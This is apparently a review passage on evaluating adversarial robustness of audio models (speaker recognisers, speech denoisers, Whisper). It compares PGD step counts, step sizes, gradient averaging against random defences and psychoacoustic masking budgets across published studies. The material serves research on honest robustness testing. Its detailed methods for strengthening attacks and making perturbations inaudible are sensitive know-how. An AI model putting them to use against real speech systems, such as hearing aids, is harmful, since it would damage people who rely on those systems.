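Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, attacked a small convolutional network with an L∞ budget of ε = 0.002, about 30 dB below the speech. Without an attack, the network named the right speaker 94% of the time. A single step of size ε (the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM) cut that to 25%, and a hundred PGD steps of ε/5 cut it to 0%.

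Attacks on undefended networks like this one reveal little about the effect of step count, because ten steps are often enough. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training*, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, both reduced accuracy to 0% in ten steps on similar networks. Step count matters more for adversarially trained networks. All three groups trained a network on ten-step PGD examples, using the same corpus and the same budget of 0.002, and then attacked it with more than ten steps.

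| Network trained on PGD examples | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | 48% | 45% | – | 43% |
| Pal and colleagues | 78.2% | 76.6% | 75.6% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 58.2% | – | – | 53.8% |

Ten times as many steps lowered accuracy by only four or five points. Pal and colleagues also plotted results up to 100 steps and called them fairly stable. Accuracy differs by far more than that between the three networks, although the defence is nominally the same. Differences in training schedule may account for much of the gap (30 passes through the data in one study, 200 in another and 300 in the third).

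Jati and colleagues suspected that 20 to 30 steps are enough for the perturbation to reach the edge of the budget, after which further steps gain little. This can't be the whole explanation, because with steps of ε/5 a sample can get from the centre to the edge in five steps. Many different perturbations also lie on the edge, so one that has reached it may still be far from the most damaging.

The attack's loss function can also matter more than the number of steps. Pal and colleagues trained another network on perturbations that scatter its outputs for a whole batch of recordings. Its accuracy under ordinary PGD fell from 60.7% at 10 steps to 55.3% at 20 and 53.2% at 40, and seemed to be levelling off. When they switched the attack to a margin loss, which compares the correct speaker's score with that of the highest-scoring other speaker, accuracy fell to 38.5% at 10 steps and 32.5% at 40.

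### How far the search can travel

Under an L∞ budget, one PGD step changes each sample by at most α, so K steps change it by at most Kα. Dividing by ε gives the farthest that the search can travel, measured in budgets:

$$\rho = \frac{K\alpha}{\epsilon}$$

A search that starts from the unmodified recording needs a ratio of 1 to reach the boundary. A random start may put a sample at −ε when the most harmful value is +ε, and the search then needs a ratio of 2 to cross the allowed region. A search from a random start can also need a ratio of 2 under an L2 budget, where the region is a ball of diameter 2ε.

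Two more audio studies help show the range of ratios in use. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, chose step counts that limited computation but still let the attack reach the edge of the budget. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, used PGD as a baseline for their own faster attack.

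| Study | Steps K | Step size α | Kα/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues, 2020 | 100 | ε/5 | 20 |
| Pal and colleagues, 2020 | 10 to 100 | ε/5 | 2 to 20 |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2021 | 7, 50 and 100 | ε/5 | 1.4, 10 and 20 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022, main tests | 10 and 100 | ε/5 | 2 and 20 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022, varied step size | 100 | ε/100 to ε/5 | 1 to 20 |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2026 | 100 | ε/40 | 2.5 |
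| Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026 | 10 | ε | 10 |

(Pal and colleagues give ε/5 as the step size for training. The table assumes that they kept it for testing.)

Some of this travel goes to waste, because the slope for a sample can change sign as the other samples move. Suppose a fraction w of a sample's steps go the wrong way. Ignoring projection, its net progress is Kα(1 − 2w), and it can cross the whole region only if

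$$w \le \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\rho}$$

A ratio of 2.5 allows one wrong step in ten, and a ratio of 20 allows nine in twenty. A ratio just above 2 is therefore enough when the slopes are steady, but probably too low when they aren't.

A low ratio is a reason to distrust an attack, but a high one is no proof of convergence. It means only that the search could have gone anywhere in the region. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by fixing the attack at 100 steps and changing α. On their PGD-trained network, steps of ε/5 have a ratio of 20 and left 53.8% accuracy. Steps of ε/40 have a ratio of 2.5 and left 47.0%. The attack with an eighth of the travel found more errors. (The 47.0% comes from a random 1,000 of the 2,887 test recordings, which adds a sampling error of about three points, less than half of the difference.)

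Chen and colleagues suggest that small steps are less likely to swing back and forth between directions, but the one smaller size they tried, ε/100, made the attack weaker than ε/40 did. This is unsurprising because 100 steps of ε/100 add up to only ε, a ratio of 1. Since their search starts at a random point, many samples could not have reached a perturbation that fools the model.

### Steps as large as the budget

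Take a single sample and suppose that the loss, as a function of its change δ, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = 1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{\epsilon} - 0.3\right)^2$$

The loss peaks at δ = 0.3ε. A step of ε from δ = 0, where the loss is 0.91, jumps over the peak to δ = ε, where the loss is 0.51. The slope there points back, so the next step returns to 0. The search keeps alternating between these two points, however many steps it takes. With steps of ε/5, it ends up alternating between 0.2ε and 0.4ε, where the loss is 0.99.

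Step size also limits which perturbations the search can reach. If α equals ε and the search starts from the unmodified recording, the change to each sample is always −ε, 0 or +ε. Steps of ε/5 allow 11 possible values, and steps of ε/40 allow 81.

FGSM takes a single step of size ε and can greatly overestimate robustness. When Joshi and colleagues used it on one undefended recogniser, accuracy was 90.0% at ε = 0.001, 92.3% at 0.01 and 93.4% at 0.1. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so FGSM must have missed stronger attacks at the two larger budgets. An iterative attack with steps of ε/5 reduced accuracy to 2.3% at ε = 0.001 and to 0% at the other two budgets.

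Repeating a large step doesn't necessarily help much. Bhattacharya and colleagues attacked CNN14, a sound classifier, on UrbanSound8K with ε = 0.01. Clean accuracy was 86.2%. One step of size ε cut it to 48.5%, and ten steps of the same size, using PGD, cut it only to 43.1%. Their Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the perturbation's size against its effect, cut accuracy to 4.7%, but they state no budget for it, so we can't attribute the whole gap to PGD's step size. Large steps can still work if the model is fragile enough. The same ten-step setting cut a speaker verification system's accuracy from 99.7% to 0.4%.

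A cleaner comparison holds the ratio of total step length to ε at 10 and changes the step size. In one set of tests, Chen and colleagues protected an older recogniser with a random defence that merges similar moments of speech. Accuracy was 40.3% after 10 steps of ε and 16.7% after 40 steps of ε/4. However, these attacks did not account for the defence, and the trend reversed when the defence added noise instead.

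### Choosing the step size

The simplest rule sets the step size to a fixed fraction of the budget, such as ε/5. The ratio of total step length to budget then grows with the number of steps, K, but the individual steps get no smaller. Accuracy can therefore stop falling at one step size even though smaller steps would still find errors, as happened on the PGD-trained network.

Another rule ties the size to the number of steps:

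$$\alpha = \frac{c\,\epsilon}{K}$$

This keeps the ratio at c. Prescott and colleagues' 100 steps of ε/40 fit the rule with c = 2.5. Doubling K halves the step size, so the search is finer but the maximum total distance it can move stays the same. If the problem was wasted movement, adding steps under this rule won't fix it.

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, changes the step size during the search. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best perturbation found so far. The large early steps explore the region and the small later ones refine the result, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess a single good step size.

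APGD is now common in image work. It is part of AutoAttack, a set of attacks that researchers have since adapted to speech. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) used APGD to make a third of its 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. APGD still needs enough steps, and it can't correct a bad loss or a misleading gradient.

### One step size for the whole curve

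An evaluator who tunes α at one budget might keep the same absolute value at every other budget. Suppose α is 0.0004, which is ε/5 at a budget of 0.002, and the attack takes ten steps from the unmodified recording.

| ε | α/ε | Kα/ε | Largest change to a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2 | 20 | 0.0002 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

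At the smallest budget, every step moves each sample from one edge of the allowed range to the other, never to a value in between. The search may therefore miss errors, so the measured accuracy could be too high.

The problem is worse at large budgets. Ten steps of 0.0004 can change a sample by at most 0.004, so at budgets of 0.004, 0.01 and 0.02 the projection does nothing, the attack produces the same perturbation, and the robustness curve is flat. A reader would think the model loses accuracy at first and then holds steady as the attack gets stronger, when the attack has actually stopped getting stronger. If the evaluator computes the area under the curve from 0 to 0.02, the flat part covers four fifths of the range.

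Making α proportional to ε prevents this. A random start wouldn't, because it adds a louder random perturbation as the budget grows but doesn't let the search move any farther.

### Defences with random behaviour

Some defences make random choices each time they process a recording, so the same input can give different outputs and different gradients. PGD then follows a direction that suited one random draw and may not suit the next. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over R draws at every step:

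$$\bar g_k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\omega_r}(x+\delta_k),\,y\big)$$

Here ωᵣ stands for the random choices on draw r. The method is usually called expectation over transformation because the average estimates the gradient of the expected loss.

Averaging matters a great deal for L∞ attacks, which use only the sign of each slope. Suppose the true slope for a sample is 1, and the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 50 draws raises this to 92%, and averaging 275 raises it to more than 99.9%.

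Chen and colleagues tried this on their own defence, feature compression. It divides a recording's acoustic features into groups of similar frames, starting from randomly chosen frames, and replaces each group with its average. They combined it with adversarial training and compared the combination with adversarial training alone, again at ε = 0.002.

| Test | PGD training alone | With feature compression | Difference |
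|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7% | 97.8% | 2.1 points |
| 10 steps of ε/5 | 58.2% | 93.7% | 35.5 points |
| 100 steps of ε/5 | 53.8% | 85.5% | 31.7 points |
| 100 steps, most damaging α tried | 47.0% | 60.6% | 13.6 points |

The attacks on feature compression averaged 50 draws in the middle two rows and 275 in the last, where the most damaging step size was ε/20. The last row again uses 1,000 recordings. Together, the changes in step size and number of draws removed more than half of the defence's apparent advantage, but the table can't show how much each contributed.

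Chen and colleagues found these settings by raising them one at a time. With steps of ε/5, accuracy barely changed beyond 100 steps. It also barely changed beyond 275 draws per step, whereas a defence that adds random noise needed only 50. An evaluator who checked only the step count would have seen accuracy level off and stopped while it was still far too high.

The stronger attack computes 27,500 gradients per recording, compared with 100 for the network without feature compression. Chen and colleagues count this extra computation as a benefit of the defence. It does help if attackers lack the computing power, but it doesn't change the worst-case accuracy, and 27,500 gradients on a small network is not much of a barrier.

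Chen and colleagues also criticise Joshi and colleagues for not handling randomness properly. Joshi and colleagues reported 97.7% accuracy at ε = 0.01 for a recogniser that adds random noise to its input. Chen and colleagues' noise defence failed against an attack that averaged gradients. The recognisers differ, so this failure doesn't prove the 97.7% wrong, but it's a good reason not to rely on that figure.

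More steps also don't make up for an inaccurate gradient. Joshi and colleagues tested a defence that resynthesises the speech with a neural vocoder before recognition. Accuracy averaged above 97% when the attack only approximated the vocoder's gradient, even with 50 or 100 steps and ten random restarts. An attack that used the exact gradient reduced accuracy to 0.8% at ε = 0.01.

More steps can weaken an attack that ignores the defence. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on an undefended recogniser and then passed them through Speex, a speech codec. Going from 10 to 100 steps raised the loss on the undefended recogniser from 46 to 67, but accuracy with the codec in place rose from 7.2% to 21.8%. The longer search had fitted the perturbation more closely to the recogniser without the codec. Convergence checks therefore have to include the defence.

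### Restarts and the cost of a search

A restart runs the whole search again from a different random point, and the evaluator counts an error if any run finds one. With S starting points, K steps and R draws per step, the number of gradients per recording is

$$S \times K \times R$$

Restarts and steps therefore compete for the same computation. A thousand gradients can pay for one run of 1,000 steps or for ten runs of 100. (Even this is only a rough measure, because a gradient takes longer on some models than on others.)

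Whether longer runs or more restarts work better depends on why runs fail. Suppose a 100-step run fools the model on a difficult recording one time in five, depending on where it starts. At least one of ten independent runs then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if the attack needs at least 80 steps to fool the model on that recording, a hundred runs of ten steps will all fail. It makes sense to lengthen a single run until its results level off, then use the remaining compute for restarts.

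### Evidence from image classifiers

Two studies from 2026 examine more closely how errors accumulate over the steps. Both are about images, so they only suggest what could happen with audio.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the step at which PGD first fooled each of three small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Call this step Tᵢ for input i, and let it be infinite if the attack never succeeds. The attacked accuracy after any number of steps k is then

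$$A(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{T_i>k\}$$

with Tᵢ = 0 for inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack. One long run therefore gives the accuracy for every shorter run as well, as long as α doesn't depend on K. If many first errors arrive near the end, the attack stopped too early.

The ordinarily trained network mostly failed at the first update. A network adversarially trained at ε = 0.1 failed at points scattered across the 20 steps, and one trained at ε = 0.2 withstood all 20 on many inputs. Durgule argues that these distributions separate robust models from weak ones better than the average loss does, because the two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves but scored 8.35% and 68.24%. That comparison is a bit unfair, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks scored 73.0% and 75.3%, and the large gap appears only at ε =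 0.2.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 image models with 10 steps of size ε/4 and then with 200 steps of size ε/10, using five starting points for each attack. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points between the two attacks. Seventeen of the 42 models lost at least 20 points.

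The ten-step attack already had ratios of 2.5 and 1, so it could reach the boundary from the centre with either step size. It still missed most of the errors on some models, and its results could not be used to predict which ones. The rank correlation between a model's ten-step score and its later loss was −0.006. Models that looked equally robust after ten steps could be very different after 200.

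Even 200 steps weren't always enough for the attack to succeed. Huang and colleagues continued to 500 steps on five of the models, and in one group of inputs where 200 steps had failed, the longer attack succeeded on 27.9%.

Longer attacks raised the recorded attack time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues offer a way to choose which models need them that takes less compute. They measure how much further ten steps reduce the right answer's lead than one step does, relative to the reduction that a straight-line approximation predicts. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss. When only 11 models could be given long tests, choosing by this measure found 11 of the 17 fragile models, while choosing by ten-step score found 5. The measure would be easy to try on audio classifiers.

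### How to show that K is large enough

An evaluator can at least show that reasonable changes to the search no longer find many new errors, and the studies above suggest a way to do it.

1. Attack the complete system with exact gradients wherever possible. If the defence is random, raise the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, and score the final perturbations on fresh draws.
2. Take a random sample of recordings and try several step sizes, such as ε/5, ε/10, ε/20 and ε/40. Choose K so that Kα/ε is at least 2 for the smallest, and preferably 5 or more. Save the step of the first error on each recording, and count the error even if later steps undo it.
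3. Double K in two ways: once with α unchanged, which gives the search more travel, and once with α halved, which makes it finer. Keep doubling until neither change finds more than a handful of new errors.
4. Add random restarts, and repeat the test with a different loss, such as the margin loss. If either finds many new errors, go back to the previous step with the stronger attack.
5. Repeat the check at the smallest and largest budgets on the curve and for every model in the comparison. A step count that is enough for one model may be far too small for another.
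6. Publish K, α, R, the number of restarts and the type of starting point, along with a plot of accuracy against steps.

If doubling K finds no new errors on n recordings that survived the shorter attack, the longer attack could still succeed on up to about 3/n of such recordings, at 95% confidence. That limit is 1% with 300 survivors, which is good enough for most comparisons, but 10% with 30, which could easily change the ranking of two models.

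## Speech denoisers: equal steps, equal computing time and limits based on hearing

Counting an attack's effort in steps works well unless the models run at very different speeds. In that case, an evaluator has to choose whether to attack every model for the same number of steps or the same computing time.

In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four open-source speech denoisers, using equal computing time for each. Speech denoisers are models that take a noisy recording and return a cleaner one. The attacks turned the output of all four into gibberish, though less reliably for one. This is surprising because denoisers learn to remove added noise, which might be expected to help them remove adversarial perturbations too.

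A denoiser has no label to get wrong, so they scored it with short-time objective intelligibility (STOI). This formula compares a recording with the original clean speech and estimates how much of it a listener would understand, on a scale from −1 to 1. They report how much the denoiser changes the score:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{STOI}} = \mathrm{STOI}(\text{clean},\text{output}) - \mathrm{STOI}(\text{clean},\text{input})$$

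A positive value means the denoiser helped. Without an attack, the four models gained between 0.03 and 0.06 on mildly noisy speech. Under attack, three of them lost about 1.

### One hour per attack

Each attack used PGD and ran for about an hour on an Nvidia L40S GPU. That was enough for 20,000 steps on Demucs and Full-SubNet+, 10,000 on MP-SENet and 5,000 on FRCRN. Schwarzer and colleagues argue that the time an attack takes is part of its difficulty. If a slow model takes four times as long to attack, giving the attacker four times as long would hide a practical advantage of that model.

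However, slowing down the search doesn't change the worst case, as with feature compression in the previous section. If the attack on FRCRN was still improving when the hour ended, FRCRN's slowness makes it look more robust than it is. A developer could even improve a model's score by adding useless computation. Someone determined to sabotage a hearing aid could probably run a GPU overnight. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they want evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker.

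Giving each attack equal computing time also makes the results depend on quirks of the software. MP-SENet used so much memory that Schwarzer and colleagues cut its clips from ten seconds to five, which presumably made each step faster. The high memory use turned out to come from a bug in the model's default settings.

However, attacks with the same number of steps can take very different amounts of computing time. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) used 150 attack steps on each of three denoisers. Two of the models run their network once per recording. The third is a diffusion model, which starts from a noisy version of the recording and refines it by running a similar network 25 times. Each attack step on it therefore takes at least 25 times as long, and an equal-time rule would have allowed only about six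 steps, too few for a trustworthy test.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attacks on image classifiers at an equal number of forward passes, which run the model, and backward passes, which compute its gradients. This is fairer than counting steps when one attack uses several passes per step. It wouldn't change much for the four denoisers, which all faced the same attack. *AttackBench* also reports running time separately, which is worth copying because it lets readers see both how much damage an attack did and how long it took.

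### The check with 5,000 steps

Schwarzer and colleagues repeated the attack with 5,000 steps for every model to see whether equal computing time had distorted the ranking. They used 20 recordings with echo and with background noise 30 dB below the speech.

| Model | Steps in one hour | Change in STOI, main results | Change in STOI after 5,000 steps (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-SubNet+ | 20,000 | −0.49 | −0.34 ± 0.25 |
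| FRCRN | 5,000 | −0.99 | −1.03 ± 0.16 |
| Demucs | 20,000 | −1.08 | −1.08 ± 0.18 |
| MP-SENet | 10,000 | −1.25 | −1.26 ± 0.10 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. Schwarzer and colleagues take this as evidence that slowness is not why FRCRN ranks above Demucs and MP-SENet.

The check supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that the faster models' extra steps didn't cause the ranking. But it reduced only those models' steps and left FRCRN at 5,000, so neither column can show whether FRCRN's score would keep falling between 5,000 and 20,000 steps. Demucs scored about the same after 5,000 steps as after 20,000, which suggests that its attack had levelled off, but some of the image classifiers in the previous section needed far more steps than others. Running FRCRN for 20,000 steps would settle the question, and would take 80 GPU-hours for all 20 recordings at four hours each.

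FRCRN and Demucs are also too close to rank. After 5,000 steps they differ by 0.05, which is about the standard error of that difference with 20 recordings each, assuming the two sets of scores are independent. The statistical evidence that MP-SENet ranks last is much stronger, but its clips were half as long.

### Gradients too large to use

Full-SubNet+ is far ahead of the other three because the attack on it is faulty. Schwarzer and colleagues found that the norm of the model's gradient often reached 10³⁰ or more. They scaled every gradient down to a norm of at most 10, but the calculation remained unstable.

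Gradients can explode like this because computing them involves multiplying the slopes of many operations in a row. Full-SubNet+ has recurrent layers, which carry information from each moment of the recording to the next. Suppose the model divides ten seconds of audio into 625 moments, and the gradient grows by 12% at each one. It then grows by a factor of 1.12 to the power 625 in total, which is more than 10³⁰.

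Such a gradient is nearly useless even if it is calculated exactly. STOI can change by at most 2, so a slope of 10³⁰ can hold only over a distance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰. The smallest change that 16-bit audio can represent is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the gradient doesn't describe what happens over any step the attack could take. Scaling the gradient down shortens the step but doesn't change its unhelpful direction.

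All this makes harmful perturbations within the budget harder to find by following gradients but doesn't remove any of them, so evaluators don't count it as robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on missing, random, vanishing or exploding gradients. With attacks designed around these problems, they broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly.

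They also warn evaluators to be suspicious if a single-step attack does better than a long one, if random search finds errors that PGD missed, or if an attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs. One remedy is to run the real model forwards but compute the gradient through a smoother approximation of the troublesome part. Another is to estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes.

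Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that attacks without gradients might do more damage to Full-SubNet+, but they didn't try any. Perturbations computed on the other denoisers left Full-SubNet+ unharmed, but this is weak evidence that it is robust, because perturbations computed on one denoiser failed on every other. The −0.49 is therefore only a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, and Full-SubNet+ may be as fragile as the rest.

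The diffusion model's apparent robustness also deserves suspicion. Makarov and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation and tried to make each denoiser output a sentence of the attacker's choice. They measured WER against that sentence, so a lower WER means a stronger attack. The WER was 2% for the simplest model and 47% for the diffusion model. The diffusion model adds random noise as it runs, and freezing that noise lowered its WER to 27%. Cutting the number of refinement steps from 25 to 15 lowered the WER to 22%, and using 35 steps raised it to 57%.

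Makarov and colleagues see the randomness as built-in protection. But Athalye and colleagues list both random outputs and long chains of network runs among the things that make gradients unreliable. The attack used the gradient from one random draw at each step instead of averaging over several, so a stronger attack could well shrink the gap.

### A budget based on hearing

Both denoiser studies limited the perturbation according to what a person could hear. They relied on masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch or time. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had already used masking to attack speech recognisers, with the model of hearing that MP3 encoders use to determine which details to discard.

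The calculation starts by cutting the recording into short overlapping frames and measuring the energy at each frequency. It then finds the peaks that are loud enough to mask other sounds and estimates how far each peak's masking spreads to neighbouring frequencies. Finally, it combines these effects with the quietest level people can hear in silence to get a masking threshold for every frame and frequency. In theory, a listener cannot hear anything below this threshold.

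Schwarzer and colleagues added masking over time. In their model, a loud sound can hide quieter sounds that come up to 100 milliseconds after it and, more weakly, those that come up to 20 milliseconds before it. Where several thresholds apply, they use the highest.

After each PGD step, they bring the perturbation back below the threshold. Let δ̃ be the perturbation's component at frame τ and frequency ω, P its level in decibels and θ the threshold. Then

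$$\tilde\delta_{\tau,\omega} \leftarrow \tilde\delta_{\tau,\omega}\cdot\min\left(1,\;10^{(\theta_{\tau,\omega}-P_{\tau,\omega})/20}\right)$$

If the threshold is 30 dB, the formula halves the amplitude of a component at 36 dB and leaves one at 25 dB unchanged. This scaling replaces the projection in ordinary PGD, although it doesn't always give the nearest allowed perturbation.

They also lowered every threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They did this because listeners in earlier studies could still detect perturbations that were supposedly masked. In 2019, for example, Qin and colleagues played people an original recording and a masked attack and asked which sounded more natural. People chose the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

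### Tightening the limit

Schwarzer and colleagues repeated their attacks with the threshold lowered by 8, 12 and 16 dB. For the 16 dB reduction, they also made the masking after a loud sound fade twice as fast. Tighter limits weakened the attack, mostly on recordings with little noise and no echo, where there is less sound to mask a perturbation. But even under the tightest limit, the attack did substantial damage on average. The researchers heard a crackle at the loosest limit, which disappeared as they tightened it.

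These results are averages over all four models, so they can't show whether the models' ranking changes as the budget shrinks. They also include Full-SubNet+, whose scores reflect the failing gradients as well as the budget.

Makarov and colleagues varied a masking limit and an L2 budget separately. Their masking tolerance works in the opposite direction, so a tolerance of 20 dB lets the perturbation rise 20 dB above the threshold, to ten times the threshold's amplitude. These results are for their simplest denoiser, again with WER measured against the attacker's sentence.

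| Masking tolerance | L2 budget (on the spectrogram) | WER | Mean SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | none | 23% | 7.7 dB |
| 20 dB | 15 | 17% | 5.6 dB |
| 20 dB | 10 | 20% | 12.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 6 | 45% | 21.2 dB |
| 20 dB | 3 | 117% | 32.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 10 | 49% | 12.1 dB |
| 0 dB | 10 | 137% | 7.9 dB |

Tightening either limit eventually stopped the attack. The attack failed at a tolerance of 0 dB, whereas Schwarzer and colleagues succeeded at 12 dB below the threshold. Their main attack ran for thousands of steps instead of 150 and only had to ruin the speech, which is much easier than replacing it with a chosen sentence.

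The first two rows suggest that 150 steps were too few. Removing the L2 budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, yet the WER rose from 17% to 23%. That difference is small, but a separate score for how closely the output matched the attacker's speech also got worse, from 0.73 to 0.65.

### What listeners heard

A masking threshold predicts what people can hear, so Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on 15 audio and multimedia researchers. They used five-second clips and three of the denoisers, leaving out Full-SubNet+.

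In the first task, participants transcribed 18 clips: six attacked recordings before denoising, six unattacked recordings after denoising, and six attacked recordings after denoising. They understood the first two kinds reasonably well but got almost no words right in the third, so the perturbation clearly ruined the speech only after denoising. At 95% confidence, their average word accuracy on the denoised attacked recordings was at least 46 percentage points lower than on the attacked recordings before denoising, and at least 45 points lower than on the denoised unattacked recordings.

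The second task was an ABX test, in which a listener hears two clips, A and B, and says which of them matches a third, X. Each participant compared 12 pairs of attacked and unattacked recordings. They were right 59% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval was 47.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

It is also compatible with some people hearing the perturbation some of the time. If a listener hears the difference in a share h of pairs and guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is

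$$a = h + \frac{1-h}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = 2a-1$$

An accuracy of 59% corresponds to hearing the difference in 18% of pairs. The 180 answers aren't independent, because the same 15 people judged the same 12 pairs. If they were independent, 59% would be about 2.4 standard errors above chance, which would normally count as significant. Schwarzer and colleagues allowed for the dependence by resampling both people and pairs. They found large differences between participants and between clips, and they describe the result as preliminary support for imperceptibility, which seems about right.

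The listening study also used the 16 dB reduction, while the main attacks used 12 dB, so the perturbations used for the main scores could be louder than the ones the participants judged.

### What a limit guarantees

A norm limit sets an exact bound on a perturbation's size but doesn't determine whether anyone will hear it. The L2 norm weights energy equally at every frequency, while human hearing is more sensitive to some frequencies than others. In *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 112 listeners for several kinds of interference, matching budgets where possible. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher means more audible, interference between 5 and 20 Hz scored 1.33, barely above the 1.17 for clean audio. Every other kind scored at least 3.75.

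A masking limit makes attacks much less noticeable to listeners than an L∞ limit does. In Qin and colleagues' study, people reported noise in 66% of the recordings attacked under an L∞ limit, 23% of those attacked under a masking limit and 19% of the clean ones.

Schwarzer and colleagues compared the limits on one recording by adjusting each until the attack on Demucs did about the same damage. They report that the attacks under L∞ and L2 limits put energy at frequencies and moments where people notice it. When they left out masking over time, they had to raise the threshold by 3.6 dB to get the same damage. They published the audio so that others can judge, but didn't run a listening test on it.

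A masking limit guarantees only that the perturbation stays below a model's estimate of what people can hear. The estimate can be wrong for a particular listener, and part of it assumes a playback volume, so someone who turns the sound up may hear a perturbation that was meant to be inaudible.

A masking limit is also a poor measure of the perturbation's energy. When Makarov and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 20 dB to 0 dB at the same L2 budget, the mean SNR fell from 12.9 to 7.9 dB, so the perturbation became louder relative to the recording. Louder or noisier recordings can mask more, so a 12 dB reduction allows a different amount of energy on every clip. Papers that plot robustness against a masking limit should also report the resulting SNRs so that readers can compare the curves with those from other studies.

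## Whisper and other speech recognisers: setting budgets by signal-to-noise ratio

Many evaluations of speech recognisers use the SNR as the budget, instead of reporting it afterwards. These budgets are harder to compare than they look, because an attack at 30 dB in one study can be much stronger than one at 30 dB in another, depending on which norm the limit applies to and which part of the recording it covers.

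### Whisper in 2022

Whisper copes unusually well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it copes equally well with adversarial perturbations. They ran untargeted PGD on 75 LibriSpeech recordings, taking 200 steps of ε/10. Two of their budgets limited the L2 norm, at 40 and 35 dB, and two set the same L∞ limit for every recording. (Their list of settings gives 30 dB where their results give 35.) These are the WERs for the multilingual models:

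| Whisper model | Parameters | Clean | 40 dB (L2) | 35 dB (L2) | ε = 0.0015 (L∞) | ε = 0.005 (L∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 96.1% | 103% | 104% | 107% |
| Base | 74 million | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% | 96.7% | 102% |
| Small | 244 million | 2.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 77.4% | 89.8% |
| Medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 49.3% | 63.3% |
| Large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 38.8% | 49.2% |

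Whisper's tolerance of noise didn't protect it from adversarial attacks. Olivier and Raj ran the same attacks on a recogniser about the size of Whisper Small but trained only on LibriSpeech. Under white noise as loud as the speech, Whisper Small's WER was 52% and the other model's was 89%. Under attack at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, their WERs were 62% and 63%.

Larger models had lower WERs, though the search may partly explain this. The attack ran for the same 200 steps on every model, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, note that depth can make a network's gradients less useful to an attacker. Attack settings also matter when comparing these results with later ones. In 2026, Prescott and colleagues measured a WER of 77% on Whisper Base at ε = 0.005, where Olivier and Raj had measured 102%. The later study used peak-normalised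 recordings, and its search could move only an eighth as far relative to the budget. Either difference may explain part of the gap.

The average SNRs that Olivier and Raj report for their L∞ attacks, 38 dB at ε = 0.005 and 49 dB at ε = 0.0015, are probably too high. A perturbation at 49 dB has about a third of the norm that a 40 dB limit allows, yet the attack at ε = 0.0015 did more damage than the 40 dB attack on every model. Jati and colleagues give an SNR of about 30 dB for ε = 0.002 on LibriSpeech, which implies roughly 32 dB at 0.0015 and 22 dB at 0.005. Spreading the perturbation's values evenly between −ε and ε, instead of setting them all to ±ε, would raise the SNR by only 4.8 dB. Perhaps the reported averages compare peaks instead of energies. A recording whose loudest sample is 0.4 peaks 38 dB above an ε of 0.005 and 49 dB above an ε of 0.0015. If so, the L∞ attacks did more damage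 than the 40 dB attack because they were louder.

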